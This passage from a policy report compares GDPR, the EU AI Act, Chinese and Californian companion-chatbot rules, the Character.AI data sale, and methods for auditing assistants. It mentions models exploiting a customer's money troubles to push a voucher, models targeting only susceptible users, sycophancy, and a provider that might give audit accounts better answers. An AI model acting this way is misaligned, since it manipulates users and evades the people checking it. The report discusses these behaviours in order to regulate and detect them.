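The GDPR applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the companies are based. The right of access in Article 15 entitles Nadia to the copy of her data mentioned earlier and to information such as why the company uses the data and who receives it. Article 17 lets her demand erasure in some circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs the data, or when she withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping it. The company can refuse if, for example, it needs the data to meet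 a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. Nadia also has an unconditional right to stop a company using her data for direct marketing.

Inferences about an identifiable person are generally personal data, whether or not they are true. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers in an accountancy exam were the candidate's personal data. In 2022, it held that data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation gets the special protection given to sensitive data. A stored note that Nadia is probably pregnant should therefore count as sensitive personal data, even if she never mentioned a pregnancy.

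These rights are harder to use when a model makes an inference during a conversation without storing it, because there may be nothing to copy or erase. They are also hard to apply to a model's weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that regulators must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

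Nadia's sister has the same rights against the provider, but to use them she would first have to suspect that it held information about her. The provider would then have to find mentions of her in other people's chats and reply without revealing Nadia's secrets.

Truly anonymous information falls outside the GDPR. The law can restrict how a provider produces a finding about night-shift workers, but once the finding describes only the group, Nadia can't have it erased. The GDPR would apply again if the provider used the finding to profile her, because it would then be processing data about her.

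Regulators have enforced the GDPR against chatbot companies. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to those who supply AI systems in the EU and those who use them professionally. One of its bans covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban, which also requires significant harm, covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific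 social or economic situation.

An earlier draft of the AI Act was narrower. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, objected that the draft concentrated on subliminal techniques, for which there was little evidence of any effect. It also proposed that the law recognise any measurable psychological difference as a vulnerability if a company exploited it. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it added people's social or economic situation as a vulnerability, but not personality. It didn't adopt the commentary's proposals to count lost time and autonomy as harms, or to require informed consent for experiments that materially change people's behaviour.

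In the experiment described earlier, models used an airline customer's money troubles to push a voucher, which might well count as exploiting an economic situation. But a regulator would have to show that the $270 she stood to lose was significant harm. The Act is harder to apply to a common bias. It covers harm to groups and harm that builds up over time, but if an assistant moves millions of people by one point each, there may be no one who made a different decision and suffered significantly from it.

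The bans have applied since February 2025. Fines have been available since August 2025 and can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. There is no well-known case of a regulator fining a chatbot provider under Article 5.

### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, address dependence more directly. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules don't cover work assistants, customer service, education or question-answering tools unless they provide such interaction. It is unclear whether they cover a general assistant that Nadia uses for spreadsheets by day and for her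 family troubles in the evening.

Providers must not pander excessively to users, induce emotional dependence, or use emotional manipulation to get users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. They must show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use and let people leave without trying to keep them talking. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

The rules also require providers to let users copy and delete their chat histories. Providers need explicit consent to share these histories with third parties and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in them, unless other laws provide otherwise. They must also assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

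Other provisions could make the combined risk worse. Providers must collect details such as a user's age and emergency contact, and must watch conversations closely enough to notice a crisis. Like China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the law also requires content to follow "socialist core values", and it applies the same standard to training data. So although the law stops a company from manipulating its users, it also requires a political slant in what the company tells all of them.

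The largest fine the rules themselves set is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, which a large company would barely notice. Regulators can also order a provider to stop offering a service, which is probably the stronger threat. Before the rules took effect, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent said they would remove custom characters from their chatbots, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI ‘girlfriends’, virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China*, and the companion app Miaoshi announced its closure. The regulator has also had more than 3,500 AI products removed, but under a separate campaign that began in April, so those removals aren't evidence that the new rules work.

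### California's companion-chatbot laws

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it may well cover general assistants with memory. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if users might otherwise think it was human, and must have procedures for conversations about suicide. They must also report on those procedures annually from 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026).

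A second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", replaces the first law's duties towards known minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It requires operators to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

One of those protections directly limits what a service can learn. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that a child's account must have persistent memory switched off by default, with some exceptions from the age of 16. The account must also limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence or flattering users excessively, and must have independent auditors check child safety.

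The law does much less for Nadia, who is an adult. To prove her age, she may have to give companies an identity document or a face scan, adding to what they hold about her. The audits cover child safety, so auditors don't have to check whether a model slants its answers to adults.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Private lawsuits require actual harm, with a threshold of "serious emotional distress" for emotional harm and more than $1,000 for financial harm, according to Mondaq's *California Opens the Courthouse Door*. Adam's Law is too new to have produced cases, and no enforcement action under SB 243 is widely known. American officials have also relied on older laws. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* describes a letter in which 42 attorneys general warned that "sycophantic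 and delusional" answers might violate consumer-protection and children's privacy laws.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and its users' conversations became part of the assets it could sell. Its privacy policy had said it did not sell personal information for money.

The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered more than $32 million for the brand, apps, models and adult users' chats, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Character.AI argues that it is selling a working platform, not a set of data, and that the chats have to move with it so that people can keep their characters and histories. This is reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose them.

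A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Character.AI has since said it won't transfer any account belonging to someone under 18.

The states also object more generally that the contract wouldn't oblige the buyer to keep Character.AI's privacy promises or honour deletion requests after the sale, and that the buyer could sell the data on without telling users or the court. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* adds that the sale includes risk scores Character.AI gave to users it flagged. These scores are inferences about users, many of whom may not know the scores exist. The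 lead bidder was formed one day before Character.AI chose it and hasn't disclosed its owners.

The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Users who wanted to leave could export their conversations, though Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* warns that another chatbot may not be able to import them. Anita Gurumurthy, who directs the Indian organisation IT for Change, wants Indian law to require notice before such a transfer so that users have time to delete their data. Notice would help people who still read messages from the company, but not bystanders or people who have forgotten they have an account.

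### Comparing answers to matched profiles

Most of these laws depend on someone noticing that a service treats people badly. Auditors can look for this by creating fake users who differ in one respect. They might set up two accounts with the same job, town and family, make one short of money, and use each to ask the service whether to accept a voucher instead of a refund. They would repeat this with many pairs, ask in random order, and have people who don't know which account is which score the answers. If the answers differ more than chance would explain, the difference in profiles probably caused it.

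Comparing two profiles can't reveal a slant that affects both equally. To detect it, the auditors would need to use the wider comparison across users described earlier and ask for arguments both for and against the driving charge.

The number of trials depends on how small a difference the auditors want to find. For a yes-or-no result, each group needs about

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the usual rate of the result and δ is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size. If the voucher recommendation appears in about half of the answers, the auditors need

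16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,600 trials per group for a difference of 5 points

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 40,000 trials per group for a difference of 1 point

Twenty answers from one account are not independent trials, because they share the account's history. If the correlation between answers from the same account is 0.1, auditors need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many answers as they would if the answers were independent. To detect a 5-point difference, they need 4,640 answers in each group, 20 from each of 232 accounts.

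Targeted misbehaviour can be much easier to find if auditors choose the right user profile. The model in the earlier example misbehaved with 90% of susceptible users and nobody else, so a few trials on a susceptible profile would reveal the problem. But it is difficult to know in advance what makes a user susceptible.

Artificial accounts are also a poor substitute for people who have used an assistant for years. A year of invented conversations may lack the contradictions and unresolved worries in Nadia's, and a background process like dreaming needs real time to pass before it can update a profile. If each of the 464 accounts needed 300 earlier conversations, the auditors would have to produce 139,200 conversations before starting the audit. A provider might also recognise the accounts as artificial and give them better answers. Even a perfect audit would show only what the assistant said,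 because an artificial user can't become attached to it or follow its advice.

Volunteers could ask an agreed question from their own accounts and send the answers to the auditors. This would be slower than using artificial accounts and would expose some of the volunteers' private lives to the auditors, but it would test the records that companies actually hold on people.

### Should an assistant owe its user loyalty?

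Doctors and lawyers have duties to the people who confide in them. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in the 2010s that companies holding personal data should have similar duties, as "information fiduciaries". Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2021 for a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies from using people's data, or designing products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

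Such a duty would cover several cases that other laws miss. An assistant that used Nadia's money worries to sell her something would breach the duty, even if her loss was too small for the AI Act to apply. So would one that secretly favoured its owner or a government when she asked for advice. The duty could also bind any new owner of her record, if lawmakers wrote it that way.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of these companies already owe duties to shareholders, whose profits may depend on practices that loyalty to users would forbid. A legislature could say which duty comes first, but courts would still have to decide what loyalty means in ordinary cases. For example, an advertisement for blackout blinds might serve both Nadia and the company. A model might also please her by telling her she was right about her sister, even if that was bad advice.

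Proving that an assistant had breached a duty to act in its user's interests would be expensive, because a disloyal answer can look like an honest mistake. The duty might even give the company a reason to learn more about the user. It would also protect the user better than it would protect her sister, because the assistant would owe her sister nothing unless the law included bystanders.

A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. It could require companies to disclose when payments or their own commercial interests affect personal advice, and to record changes to training goals and system prompts. Auditors could check those records without having to decide what is best for each user.

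### Access for independent researchers

To see how a company's changes to its model affect users, researchers need data from many people over time as well as records of the changes. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The Act's data access rules cover an AI assistant only if the European Commission designates the service, or part of it, as such a platform or search engine. Elsewhere, access mostly depends on the company's willingness to grant it, as Anthropic did when it let three teams study conversations with Claude.

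The strongest objection to wider access is that it could expose the people it is meant to protect, even with their names removed. Researchers can avoid much of this risk by sending their analysis to the company and receiving only totals, as in the OpenAI study described earlier, but they then depend on the company to run the analysis honestly.

The computing seems affordable, since analysing 250,000 conversations would cost about $122 at the 2024 price for Clio. Staff time for privacy checks would probably cost far more. A regulator could require the company to pay for access and let an independent body choose the projects, so that the company couldn't turn down awkward questions.

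The most useful studies would run experiments as well as analyse old conversations. A provider could delay an update for a random half of the users who agreed to take part, and months later researchers could compare the two halves' reliance on the assistant or their opinions. To catch a company that supplied incomplete data, researchers could compare its figures with histories that volunteers obtained under the GDPR and donated, as participants in the study by Dash and colleagues did. That check would cover only what the company includes in the file it sends to users.
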